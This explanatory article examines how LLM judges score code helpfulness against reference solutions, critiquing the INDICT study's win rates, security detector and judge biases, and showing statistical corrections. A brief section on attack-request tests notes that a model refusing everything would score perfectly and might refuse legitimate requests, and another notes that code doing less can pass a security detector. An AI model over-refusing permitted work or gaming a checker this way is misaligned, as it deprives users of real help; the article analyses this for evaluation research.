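# Using LLM judges to score the helpfulness of outputs that exceed reference solutions

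## What a pairwise helpfulness verdict measures

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to evaluate outputs, usually because human raters cost too much or work too slowly. In pairwise judging, the model sees one task and two outputs and picks the better one. LLM judging has spread from chatbots to software. By August 2025, *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had counted 42 studies that used LLM judges in software engineering, 27 of them on generated code.

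Benchmarks for code generation often come with a *reference*, a solution to each task written in advance by a programmer or another program. The *candidate* is the output of the system under evaluation. Some papers now report that their candidates are more helpful than the references, based on an LLM judge's choices. To assess such a claim, a reader needs to know what the judge saw and how its choices were converted into a percentage.

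### One comparison from start to finish

Take a made-up task: write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers. The reference is terse.

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The candidate is longer, with input checks and comments.

```python
def average(numbers):
    """Return the arithmetic mean of a list of numbers."""
    # Check that the input is a list
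    if not isinstance(numbers, list):
        raise TypeError("numbers must be a list")
    # Avoid division by zero
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return 0.0
    # Add up the values and divide by how many there are
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The two functions return the same result for any non-empty list of numbers. The reference stops with a division error on an empty list, while the candidate returns zero.

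The researcher now pastes the task and both functions into a prompt, under the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published a prompt for this purpose. They instruct the model to act as an impartial judge and to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, considering "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The model must ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It writes a short explanation and ends with a letter: A, B, or C for a tie. (Two of these instructions sit awkwardly together, since detail counts and length does not, and in code extra detail usually takes extra lines.)

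For the averaging task, the judge might explain that B handles the empty list and includes documentation, then answer B. That choice is the *verdict*. The researcher repeats the procedure for every task in the benchmark and reports the *win rate*, the share of tasks on which the judge chose the candidate over its opponent.

The win rate depends on how the researcher counts ties. Suppose that over 100 tasks the candidate wins 48, the reference wins 32 and 20 end in ties. If the researcher drops the ties, the win rate is 48/80, or 60%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 58%, and counting only outright wins gives 48%. Under the first two rules, but not the third, a 50% win rate means that neither side is ahead, so a reader needs to know which rule the researcher used. The win rate also doesn't reflect the margin of each win, so a win due to a tidy comment counts as much as a win due to a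 fixed bug.

### Answer key or opponent

In that example the reference was an *opponent*, one of two anonymous answers, and the candidate could beat it. In *INDICT*, Le, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used references this way to evaluate a code-writing system, fixing the reference's own score at 50%.

Other researchers use the reference as an *answer key* against which the judge marks the candidate, so the best a candidate can do is match it. In *VerifyBench* (2025), for example, a prompt for marking mathematics tells the judge to check only whether the candidate's final result agrees with the reference answer, with the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself".

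He and colleagues formally define an LLM judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation (one output at a time, two, or more), the criteria, the items to judge and, optionally, a reference. The function returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and feedback. Under this definition, an answer key is the reference, whereas an opponent is one of the items to judge, alongside the candidate, and nothing marks it as the better of the two.

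Answer keys work well when they are correct. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve the question on its own and then gave it that solution as a key, it failed in 3 of 20.

### When the candidate is better than the reference

The older automatic way to grade code is to measure how similar it is to the reference. CodeBLEU, the most popular such score, averages four kinds of overlap: shared word sequences, shared sequences with extra weight on the programming language's keywords, matching syntax trees and matching data flow. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, found 93 publications from 2021 to 2025 that relied on it. Similarity scores are highest for a copy of the reference, so a candidate that adds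 something useful still can't score above the copy.

Similarity to a reference is also a poor measure of whether code works. Dristi and Dwyer give the example of a short program that checks whether a word is a palindrome. Changing one operator from "not equal" to "equal" breaks the program, yet the broken version has a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original, while a working one-line rewrite scores 0.48. All four code metrics they tested had a moderate or very strong correlation with surface similarity, even between programs that did the same thing. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark that still uses CodeBLEU, reduces the problem by comparing each candidate with several references and keeping the highest score. It acknowledges that correct code may still lose points for taking an approach that none of the references took.

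Machine translation reached this point before code did. WMT, a recurring evaluation campaign for translation systems, has annotators mark errors in the human reference translations as well as in the machine output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines those annotations and reports that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error. When Kim and colleagues replaced the names in a reference with wrong ones, up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems switched order in a metric's ranking. Summarisation has a similar history. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries but reference-based metrics scored them lower.

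An LLM judge with an answer key has the same weakness in a milder form. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers to factual questions that were wrong according to the key but correct according to human annotators. Judges with only the key gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with independently retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Across 624 answers, marking by the key accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the key was incomplete. So a match with the key is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is weak evidence that it is wrong once candidates are good enough to be right in ways the key's author didn't foresee.

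Unit tests run a program and check its output, so a candidate's code doesn't need to resemble the reference. But a reference and a candidate that both pass every test get the same score, and tests don't measure how readable the code is. They also take a lot of work to write. Human experts could make the comparison, but in a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialist knowledge it requires.

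Pairwise judging by a model avoids most of these obstacles. It needs no key or test suite, and the judge can rate the candidate above the reference. Scoring each output separately also allows this, but Zheng and colleagues argued that separate scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found pairwise comparison more accurate than separate scores at picking out the correct program. The choice isn't settled, though, and *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, uses separate scores because the order of outputs can't influence a judge that sees only one.

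### What "helpful" covers in code

Papers use "helpfulness" in several senses. Le and colleagues use it to mean that the output fits the intentions and requirements of the task. *DevBench* uses it to mean that a completion advances the task, and scores this separately from relevance to the surrounding code. Zheng and colleagues list helpfulness as one of six factors in their prompt, and acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. Jiang and colleagues separate functionality (whether the program works) from quality (things like readability and style).

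For code, a verdict on helpfulness can bundle at least five properties. The two averaging functions differ on most of them.

| Property | Terse reference | Longer candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right on every non-empty list | Right on every non-empty list |
| Fit to the request | Does what the user asked | Does what the user asked, and adds a type check |
| Readability | One line of working code | Ten lines, with comments that mostly repeat the code |
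| Robustness | Stops with an error on an empty list | Returns zero on an empty list |
| Explanation | None | A description and three comments |

The table doesn't show which function is more helpful, because that depends on what the average is for. A shop averaging its sales may want zero for a day when it sold nothing, but a clinic averaging temperature readings would much rather get an error, since a zero could be mistaken for a patient's temperature.

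*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fixed order for such cases. A judge should first ask whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and should consider style only when both answers pass. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2" because it at least attempts an answer. Under this order, style decides between the averaging functions, unless the judge counts handling of the empty list as a matter of correctness. Zheng and colleagues' prompt gives no order, which leaves the weighting to the model. The model may weigh these criteria differently from a programmer, and *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found systematic differences between the two.

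### Reliable verdicts and valid verdicts

A verdict is *reliable* if the judge gives the same one each time. It is *valid* if it depends on what researchers claim it measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) borrows both ideas from measurement theory in the social sciences, where validity comes in degrees and depends on context.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the distinction into a test. Let $J(x)$ be the verdict on an item $x$, and let $T$ be an edit to that item. They measure two probabilities:

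$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{over edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{over edits that change the correct verdict}$$

A valid judge needs both $S$ and $R$ to be high, and Chen and colleagues prove that neither limits the other. They give the analogy of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly steady but useless. Similarly, a judge that always answers B has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$.

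In the averaging task, renaming `numbers` to `values` throughout shouldn't change the verdict, but dividing by `len(numbers) - 1` in the candidate should, because the function then returns wrong averages. Whether deleting the comments should change the verdict depends on the definition of helpfulness. If helpfulness means working code, the verdict should stay the same, but if it includes explanation, the verdict may have to change. Nobody can run the test until the authors say which definition they mean.

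Chen and colleagues ran this test on seven judges, asking them whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges were very steady but missed about two thirds of the edits that changed the right answer. The task didn't involve code, so the figures don't carry over, but a researcher who checked only for consistency would have rated these judges highly.

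Adding more judges doesn't help if they all measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count false assertions by cooperating AI agents. Its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the failure when the researchers scored them in the same way. Such statements were also correlated with the treatment under study, so the errors biased the comparison instead of only adding noise. A helpfulness study risks the same bias if its system always writes comments and its judge always rewards them, and a larger benchmark would not remove it. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, say that agreement among several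 judges raises confidence but does not prove any one of them valid. They recommend checking LLM outputs against human judgment.

### Biases and the usual safeguards

Five biases come up repeatedly in work on LLM judges. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an output because of the order in which the judge sees the two. *Length bias* is a tendency to choose the longer output more often than its content justifies. *Style bias* is a tendency to choose an output for formatting, comments or wording that do not make it more useful. *Self-preference* is a tendency to favour output from the judge itself or its model family more than its quality justifies. *Machine-text preference* is a tendency to favour text written by any language model over human text of equal quality.

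Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with. Zheng and colleagues report a case where GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and rated the first one more detailed. When they reversed the order, it rated the other answer, now first, more detailed. Their remedy, *order swapping*, is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, and award a win only if the same output wins both times. Any other result is a tie. Tan and colleagues also count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Another method is to run each comparison once with the outputs in random order, so that over many tasks neither side gains from its position.

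Swapping the order of the answers turns a judge's inconsistent verdicts into ties. A judge that is easily swayed by order therefore produces many ties, and the win rate then depends more on how ties are counted. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency under swapping from 65% to 77.5% by showing it three sample judgments, but they cautioned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy.

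The other common safeguard is to anonymise the outputs. Le and colleagues removed the model names and any prose around the code. *DevBench* hid the models' identities and used a judge from a company that made none of the models it evaluated. These steps keep a judge from rewarding a famous name, but they don't change the code itself. The longer averaging function still has ten lines and three comments, whatever its label or position.

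## A published claim examined: INDICT's secure and helpful code

In 2024 a team at Salesforce Research presented INDICT, short for "Internal Dialogues of Critiques", at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. INDICT is a procedure meant to make the code that an existing language model writes both more secure and more helpful. On one benchmark, an LLM judge chose the best INDICT system's code over the secure reference solution in about two-thirds of tasks. Le and colleagues also described the work on Salesforce's website, under the title "INDICT: Towards Better Code Generation by Both Security and Helpfulness".

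Every model in the study is now several generations old, so the results don't describe current models. The study is still useful because its appendices break the results down by language and include scores for a set of insecure references, which lets a reader check how well the judge and the security measure worked.

### Two critics and a reviser

In INDICT, a language model, the *actor*, first writes a solution. Two more copies of the same model, the *critics*, then comment on it. The safety critic is prompted to put security above performance and correctness. The helpfulness critic is prompted to reverse that priority and to check whether the code meets every requirement of the task and would pass unusual test cases. Another model call summarises the exchange, and the actor rewrites the code.

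In one published example, the task was to write a Python function that runs a system command, with administrator rights if necessary. The safety critic objected that the first version would let an attacker run arbitrary code. The helpfulness critic pointed out that the code relied on alert functions that didn't exist.

The critics can search the web and Wikipedia and query GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already dated in 2024. INDICT revises the code once before running it, since running insecure code can do damage, and again after the critics see what happened when it ran. Le and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of revision, and the whole procedure took three to four times as long as generating code once. Having models repeatedly rewrite their own code without critics helped only marginally, so the reported gains don't come just from more attempts.

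### How the team scored the code

INDICT measured security with a *rule-based detector* from Meta, a program that flags insecure code by matching known patterns, without running the code. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector's 189 rules, which cover 50 types of weakness. The security score is the percentage of outputs in which the detector flags nothing.

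The INDICT paper used GPT-3.5 as a pairwise judge of helpfulness and reported the win rate. It removed the models' names and any prose around the code, and put the two outputs in random order. It also kept the security detector out of INDICT, so the critics could not tune code to the test. These are sensible precautions, but comments, extra functions and input checks still reach the judge. None of the paper's tables reports program length.

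INDICT took its tasks from two sources. CyberSecEval, the benchmark that Bhatt's team built around the detector, supplied 1,916 code completion tasks and 1,916 written instructions. INDICT compared its outputs on these tasks with those of another model, Llama2-7b-chat. It also sampled 500 tasks in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript and PHP from the CVS (Code Vulnerability and Security) dataset, which provides a secure and an insecure solution for each task. The claim about beating references comes from the CVS tasks, where INDICT compared its outputs with the secure solutions.

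Le and colleagues print ten prompts in their appendix, but not the judge's, so it's unclear how they defined "helpful" for the judge and whether it could declare a tie. Nearly all the CVS win rates for single languages are whole numbers, as they would be with 100 tasks per language and no half points for ties. The two exceptions, 51.5% and 59.6% in JavaScript, match 51 and 59 wins out of 99. So it looks as if either the judge had to pick a winner or ties counted as losses for the candidate. In the second case, 50% would not mean parity, and the published win rates would understate the candidates' helpfulness.

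### The results and their sampling error

The team applied INDICT to three models on CVS: CommandR, from the company Cohere, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

| | Win rate against secure references | Security score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure references | 50 (by definition) | 88.8 |
| Insecure references | 40.8 | 72.6 |
| CommandR | 42.5 | 77.2 |
| CommandR with INDICT | 57.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama3-8b | 47.4 | 81.8 |
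| Llama3-8b with INDICT | 62.4 | 92.6 |
| Llama3-70b | 51.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama3-70b with INDICT | 65.8 | 94.8 |

The paper has no error bars. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, Le and colleagues explain that computing them would have been too expensive with models of up to 70 billion parameters. That is a fair reason for not repeating the whole experiment several times. But the error that comes from using a sample of 500 tasks needs no further computing, only the win rate $p$ and the number of tasks $n$:

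$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Llama3-70b with INDICT, $p$ is 0.658 and $n$ is 500, which gives a standard error of 0.021. The 95% interval is $p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, which is roughly 62% to 70%. For CommandR with INDICT, the interval is 53% to 61%. All three INDICT systems are therefore above 50% by more than chance would explain. Without INDICT, neither Llama model is distinguishable from 50%, and CommandR is clearly below it.

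The gains from INDICT are also too large to be luck. They are 14.6, 15.0 and 14.8 points, against an error of about 6 points for the difference between two such win rates. (That treats the two samples as independent. They share the same tasks, so the true error is probably a little different, but it would have to be far larger to matter.)

Results for a single language are much less certain. On 100 tasks the interval is 9 to 10 points either way, so Llama3-70b's 57% in C# is compatible with no advantage. On security, CommandR's 90.4 is too close to the references' 88.8 to count as better, Llama3-8b's 92.6 is just outside the range chance would explain, and Llama3-70b's 94.8 is clearly outside it.

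These intervals allow only for the luck of the draw in choosing tasks. They say nothing about whether GPT-3.5 was judging helpfulness.

### What the judge counted as helpful

The row for the insecure references provides some evidence on that question. GPT-3.5 also compared the insecure references with the secure ones, and chose the insecure solution in 40.8% of tasks (interval about 36% to 45%).

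Suppose the two solutions to each task do the same job and differ only in the vulnerability. The insecure code would win about half the time if the judge scored only whether the code does what the user asked, and almost never if the judge could detect vulnerabilities and treated them as decisive. Its actual win rate is between the two, closer to half.

The 40.8% has several possible explanations. GPT-3.5 may have treated security as a small part of helpfulness, or as a large part but missed most of the vulnerabilities. The secure solutions may also contain more checks and error handling, which GPT-3.5 rewarded for looking thorough. Finally, if ties counted as losses and about 18% of the comparisons were ties, GPT-3.5 chose each side about equally often.

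Unless the dull explanation is right, INDICT's claims about security and helpfulness overlap. By the detector's count, CommandR's own code is less secure than the references, and INDICT brings it up to their level. If the judge gives credit for security, part of CommandR's 14.6-point rise in helpfulness is the same security gain counted again. A win over the references is harder to explain this way, since they are already secure. But if the judge rewards the extra checking that tends to accompany secure code, INDICT may win by supplying more of it than the references do.

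An experiment on CyberSecEval tasks counts against a complete overlap between safety and helpfulness in the judge's scores. INDICT ran CommandR with one critic at a time and had GPT-3.5 compare each result with CommandR's unaided code. When the critics commented only before the code ran, the safety critic alone raised the security score from 63.0 to 76.6, with a win rate of 51.4%, close to parity. The helpfulness critic alone raised the security score only to 66.0, with a win rate of 62.1%. One would hope for this pattern from a judge that can tell the two qualities apart. The pattern is less clear when the critics also comment after the code has run, because the safety critic alone then reaches a win rate of 61.4%, not far from the helpfulness critic's 66.6%.

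The paper's worked examples suggest that the team found it hard to decide when a more secure departure from the task is still helpful. One task asks for a function that builds a web address for a user's profile picture, and specifies that it should scramble the email address with MD5, an old hashing method that is no longer secure. INDICT's version uses SHA-256, which is more secure. Le and colleagues mark this as both secure and helpful, and praise its separate functions and input validation. Another task asks for the MD5 hash of a password, and there they mark INDICT's revision as secure but unhelpful because it departs from the task's requirements. Both marks are defensible, since a programmer who asks for MD5 may need it for compatibility or may just not know better. But a judge has to decide such cases too, and the win rate doesn't show how it did.

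### Security scores that depend on C++

The detector needs the same scrutiny. If it works on CVS, it should pass most of the secure references and flag most of the insecure ones.

| | C++ | C# | Java | JavaScript | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure references: security | 83 | 93 | 86 | 90 | 92 |
| Insecure references: security | 35 | 63 | 84 | 88 | 93 |
| CommandR: security | 31 | 90 | 87 | 85 | 93 |
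| CommandR with INDICT: security | 75 | 100 | 90 | 96 | 91 |
| CommandR: win rate | 38 | 38 | 42 | 51.5 | 43 |
| CommandR with INDICT: win rate | 28 | 61 | 63 | 59.6 | 74 |

The scores of the secure and insecure references differ widely in C++ and C#, but by only 2 points in Java and JavaScript. In PHP, the insecure references score 1 point higher than the secure ones. So in Java, JavaScript and PHP, the detector gives both secure and insecure code a score of around 90.

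Bhatt and colleagues reported much higher accuracy for the detector. They labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand and found that 96% of the outputs it flagged were insecure, and that it caught 79% of the insecure ones. However, they had built their test tasks from code in which the detector had already found a weakness, so the tasks concerned weaknesses for which it had rules. The CVS tasks come from a different source. If the CVS labels are right, the detector caught only 27% of the insecure references, and 29% of its flags were on secure ones. But some of the solutions labelled insecure may be harmless, and some of those labelled secure may have a different flaw. Pattern matching also has more general limits, but even without them the CVS scores mean little in three of the five languages.

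Most of INDICT's measured security gain came from C++. CommandR's average across the five languages rose by 13.2 points, 8.8 of them from C++. C++ contributed 9.6 of 10.8 points for Llama3-8b and 7.0 of 9.6 for Llama3-70b. In PHP, all three models scored slightly lower with INDICT than without it. INDICT may still have fixed many vulnerabilities in PHP or Java, but this detector would have missed them.

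### When security rises and helpfulness falls

C++ is also the language where CommandR's security score rose, from 31 to 75, while its win rate fell, from 38% to 28%. A 10-point fall on 100 tasks could be chance, but 28% is still well below parity. That low win rate is not visible in the average of 57.1%, because the other four languages average 64%.

Something similar happened on the CyberSecEval instructions in Java, where CommandR's security score rose from 58.1 to 86.3 with INDICT while its win rate against Llama2-7b-chat fell from 46.6% to 41.9%. Le and colleagues acknowledge a few exceptions and name C++ on CVS as one. Both Llama models improved on both measures there, so the problem wasn't C++ itself.

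One way to get this combination is to write code that does less. A function with an empty body contains no insecure pattern, so the detector passes it. Bhatt and colleagues published a quality measure alongside their security scores because a model that writes unusable code may look secure. They measured textual similarity to the original code, which has the faults of all text-similarity scores. INDICT's evaluation uses the judge's win rate as its quality measure, and the C++ result suggests that CommandR's revised programs may have become worse. Only compiling and running those programs would show whether they had lost functions, failed to compile or merely been rated lower by GPT-3.5.

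### GPT-3.5 as judge and adviser

The critics can consult GPT-3.5 while INDICT revises the code, and GPT-3.5 then judges the result. If GPT-3.5 recommends a certain style of error handling and the actor adopts it, GPT-3.5 may later rate that style as good practice because it matches its own advice.

Le and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. To limit contamination, they never sent GPT-3.5 the original task, only questions and code snippets that the critics had written. That makes it less likely that GPT-3.5 supplied whole solutions, but its advice still influenced the code.

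The arrangement was probably less of a problem than it looks. In another experiment, the team ran the critics with and without their outside tools, including GPT-3.5, on CommandR and three sizes of Code Llama, Meta's programming model. Without tools, the critics already had win rates of 59% to 63% against the unaided models. Adding all the tools changed those rates by between −0.3 and +1.5 percentage points, so GPT-3.5's advice can hardly have accounted for more than a small part of the gain in helpfulness, at least on those tasks.

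There is also little sign that GPT-3.5 favoured its own outputs. On the CyberSecEval instructions, it gave GPT-4's outputs a 70.6% win rate against Llama2-7b-chat and its own 61.6%. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that it didn't favour itself. Neither result is a controlled test of self-preference, because GPT-4 was better at programming.

### The evidence that the judge was valid

Le and colleagues did not have programmers check the judge's verdicts. They confirm this in the NeurIPS checklist, where they answered "not applicable" to the questions on research with human subjects. Their appendix refers instead to earlier papers, which they say found that such evaluation tools reach "decent levels of accuracy, correlating with human evaluation results on subsampled datasets".

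One of those earlier papers, by Zheng and colleagues, is best known for finding that an LLM judge agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the judge was GPT-4, and the questions covered writing, reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics and some coding. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that this level of agreement doesn't show that a judge is reliable in every domain or with every set of criteria.

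In the same study, GPT-3.5 kept its verdict in only 46.2% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, compared with 65% for GPT-4. In half of all cases it favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test, since both answers came from the same model and even people would sometimes have struggled to separate them. Because INDICT's ordering was random, this bias doesn't favour either side, but it adds near-random verdicts to the win rate, which pulls it towards 50%. Position bias therefore probably made INDICT's lead look smaller than it would have with a more consistent judge.

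Length is more of a worry, because shuffling the answers doesn't balance it out. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in only 2. This was a small test on prose, and GPT-3.5 changed between versions, so the 91.3% figure shouldn't be applied to code. Still, INDICT tends to add functions and input checks, so its team had good reason to avoid GPT-3.5 as a judge. The team also couldn't have safely borrowed a correction developed for GPT-4. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has since found that the bias towards long answers differs between model families, so a correction for one may not work for another.

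### One score for two qualities

The team compared INDICT with seven rival methods using a score called S+H, the plain average of the security percentage and the win rate. All the methods used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a random fifth of CyberSecEval, and the win rate was measured against GPT-4o-mini's own unaided code. The team also generously gave each rival a second chance with added instructions about security and helpfulness.

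| | Security | Win rate | S+H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 78.2 | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| Best rival (Self-repair with added instructions) | 86.6 | 70.9 | 78.8 |
| INDICT | 90.9 | 81.4 | 86.1 |

S+H combines an absolute score with a relative one. The security score depends only on the candidate's code and the detector, while the win rate also depends on the opponent. If the team had compared the same INDICT code with a stronger model's code, the win rate would have been lower, and so would S+H. The choice of opponent also affects how much each half contributes to the differences between methods. Here the methods differ more in win rate than in security, and about 70% of INDICT's lead over its best rival comes from the win rate, which GPT-3.5 judged.

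An average also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on the other. For CommandR in C++, the equivalent score would rise from 34.5 to 51.5, although the judge chose the revised code over the reference in only 28% of tasks. In the single-critic experiment, the safety critic alone (76.6 security, 51.4% win rate) and the helpfulness critic alone (66.0 and 62.1%) both average 64.0, but a bank or a hobbyist would prefer one system to the other.

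Neither the average nor its two parts show how often the same output was both secure and more helpful than the reference. With Llama3-70b on CVS, 94.8% of outputs passed the detector and 65.8% beat the reference, so at least 60.6% did both. For CommandR, the figures are 90.4% and 57.1%, so between 47.5% and 57.1% did both. The team could have counted these outputs directly, since it had both results for every task.

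### Attack requests

INDICT's largest gains come from a different kind of test, in which the prompts ask for help with an attack or try to trick the model into misbehaving. On 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, the share of CommandR's responses that GPT-3.5 classed as benign rose from 19.8% to 72.8%. On 500 requests to abuse a code interpreter, that share rose from 24.2% to 84.4%.

These tests have no helpfulness score. That is reasonable for plainly malicious requests, because the right response is to refuse. But a model that refused everything would score 100%, and the tests can't show whether a model has also begun to refuse legitimate requests, which can look much like malicious ones in this area. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a script that encrypts a home directory, which can protect the owner's files or hold them to ransom. Testing harmless requests of this sort,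 and having a judge or a programmer check the answers, would have shown how much the extra safety reduced helpfulness, if at all.

The claim of gains in both qualities therefore rests mainly on the insecure-coding tasks. The team also measured both on one other benchmark, a set of 100 general problems not specific to code, and reported that at least 70% of INDICT's outputs beat the unaided model's on each quality. GPT-3.5 judged both safety and helpfulness on that benchmark, so the two results are not independent.

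### Who wrote the references

Le and colleagues call the CVS references "ground-truth" solutions and credit the dataset to an organisation called CyberNative, but they don't state who or what wrote the solutions. The CVS result therefore doesn't establish that a machine beat human programmers, and they don't claim that it does.

The dataset's full name ends in "DPO", which stands for direct preference optimisation, a method of training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The dataset had no official test portion, so the team drew its own sample. Both facts suggest that CyberNative assembled the pairs as training material, in which the secure solution must be better than its insecure partner but needn't be a particularly good answer to the task. GPT-3.5 rated Llama3-70b's outputs level with these references even before INDICT revised them.

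## How judge errors become a win rate, and how expert labels correct it

INDICT's best system won 65.8% of its comparisons, but nobody measured how often the judge was wrong. Wrong verdicts can hide a large lead or produce one where none exists, depending on which side they favour. Expert labels on a sample of the tasks can correct this error.

### From two accuracies to one win rate

Suppose an expert could tell which output is more helpful on every task, with no ties. Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which the candidate is better, which is the quantity a claim about helpfulness refers to. Let $s$ be the judge's accuracy on tasks where the candidate is better, and $t$ its accuracy on tasks where the reference is better.

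The judge chooses the candidate correctly on a share $sp$ of all tasks, and mistakenly on a share $(1-t)(1-p)$. The observed win rate $w$ is the sum:

$$w = sp + (1-t)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true rate behind an observed one:

$$p = \frac{w + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula requires $s + t$ to be above 1, since otherwise the judge does no better than guessing.

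The same 65.8% can mean very different things:

| Accuracy where the candidate is better ($s$) | Accuracy where the reference is better ($t$) | True rate behind a 65.8% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% |
| 81% | 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% |

When the judge is equally accurate on both sides, with $s = t = a$, the formula simplifies to

$$w - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

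Judge errors that are equally likely whichever output is better shrink a lead but can't create one. At 70% accuracy, the measured lead is only 40% of the true lead. A candidate that is better on 90% of tasks appears to win 66%, which cuts its lead from 80 points to 32. Position bias causes errors of this kind when the order of the outputs is randomized.

Uneven errors can make a candidate appear to beat a reference it only matches. A judge with $s = 0.81$ and $t = 0.5$ gives a win rate of 65.5% to a candidate that is exactly level with the reference. A bias toward something candidates have more of than references, such as length, is enough to cause this. The bias raises $s$, because the judge picks some better candidates for the wrong reason, and it lowers $t$.

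Lee and colleagues also work out where the bias changes direction. The measured win rate is too high when $p$ is below $(1-t)/(2-s-t)$ and too low when $p$ is above it. This crossing point is 50% for a judge with equal error rates and 72% for the 81/50 judge, which therefore overstates the win rate of every candidate whose true rate is below 72%.

We can't distinguish these cases from the agreement rate alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with experts on a share $r$ of items, its win rate can be off by as much as $1 - r$ in either direction. Zheng and colleagues found 80% agreement for GPT-4. Even if INDICT's judge had matched that on code, a win rate of 65.8% would be compatible with any true rate from about 46% to 86%.

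### Correcting the win rate with expert labels

Finding $s$ and $t$ requires hand-labeled pairs, which also allow a simpler correction called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Experts label a random sample of the pairs. The researcher subtracts the experts' win rate from the judge's win rate on that sample, then subtracts the result from the judge's win rate on all the other pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues and lists eight later studies that apply it to AI evaluation.

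Here is a made-up example, in which an expert and a judge both compare 100 candidates with their references:

| | Expert chooses candidate | Expert chooses reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses candidate | 42 | 24 | 66 |
| Judge chooses reference | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The judge is right on 42 of the 52 tasks where the candidate is better (81%) and on 24 of the other 48 (50%). It chose the candidate 66 times and the expert 52 times, so it is 14 points too generous. Now suppose the judge alone compares 500 further pairs and the candidate wins 65.8%. The corrected win rate is

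$$\hat{p} = 0.658 + (0.52 - 0.66) = 0.518$$

An apparent lead of nearly 16 points on each side of parity has shrunk to about 2.

The corrected win rate has sampling error from both sets of pairs. The 500 judged pairs contribute a variance of $0.658 \times 0.342 / 500 = 0.00045$. The 100 shared pairs contribute the variance of the expert's verdict minus the judge's, divided by 100. That difference is $+1$ on 10 pairs, $-1$ on 24 and zero on the rest, so its variance is $0.34 - 0.14^2 = 0.32$, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0032. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.060, so the 95% interval is 51.8% plus or minus 12 points.

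The 100 expert labels alone give 52% plus or minus 10 points, so adding the 500 judge verdicts made the estimate less precise. This judge disagrees with the expert on a third of the pairs, and measuring its bias from only 100 pairs adds more noise than the 500 verdicts remove.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight. A refinement known as PPI++ starts from the experts' own result and adds only a fraction $\lambda$ of what the judge contributes:

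$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \bar{E}_{100} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{500} - \bar{J}_{100}\right)$$

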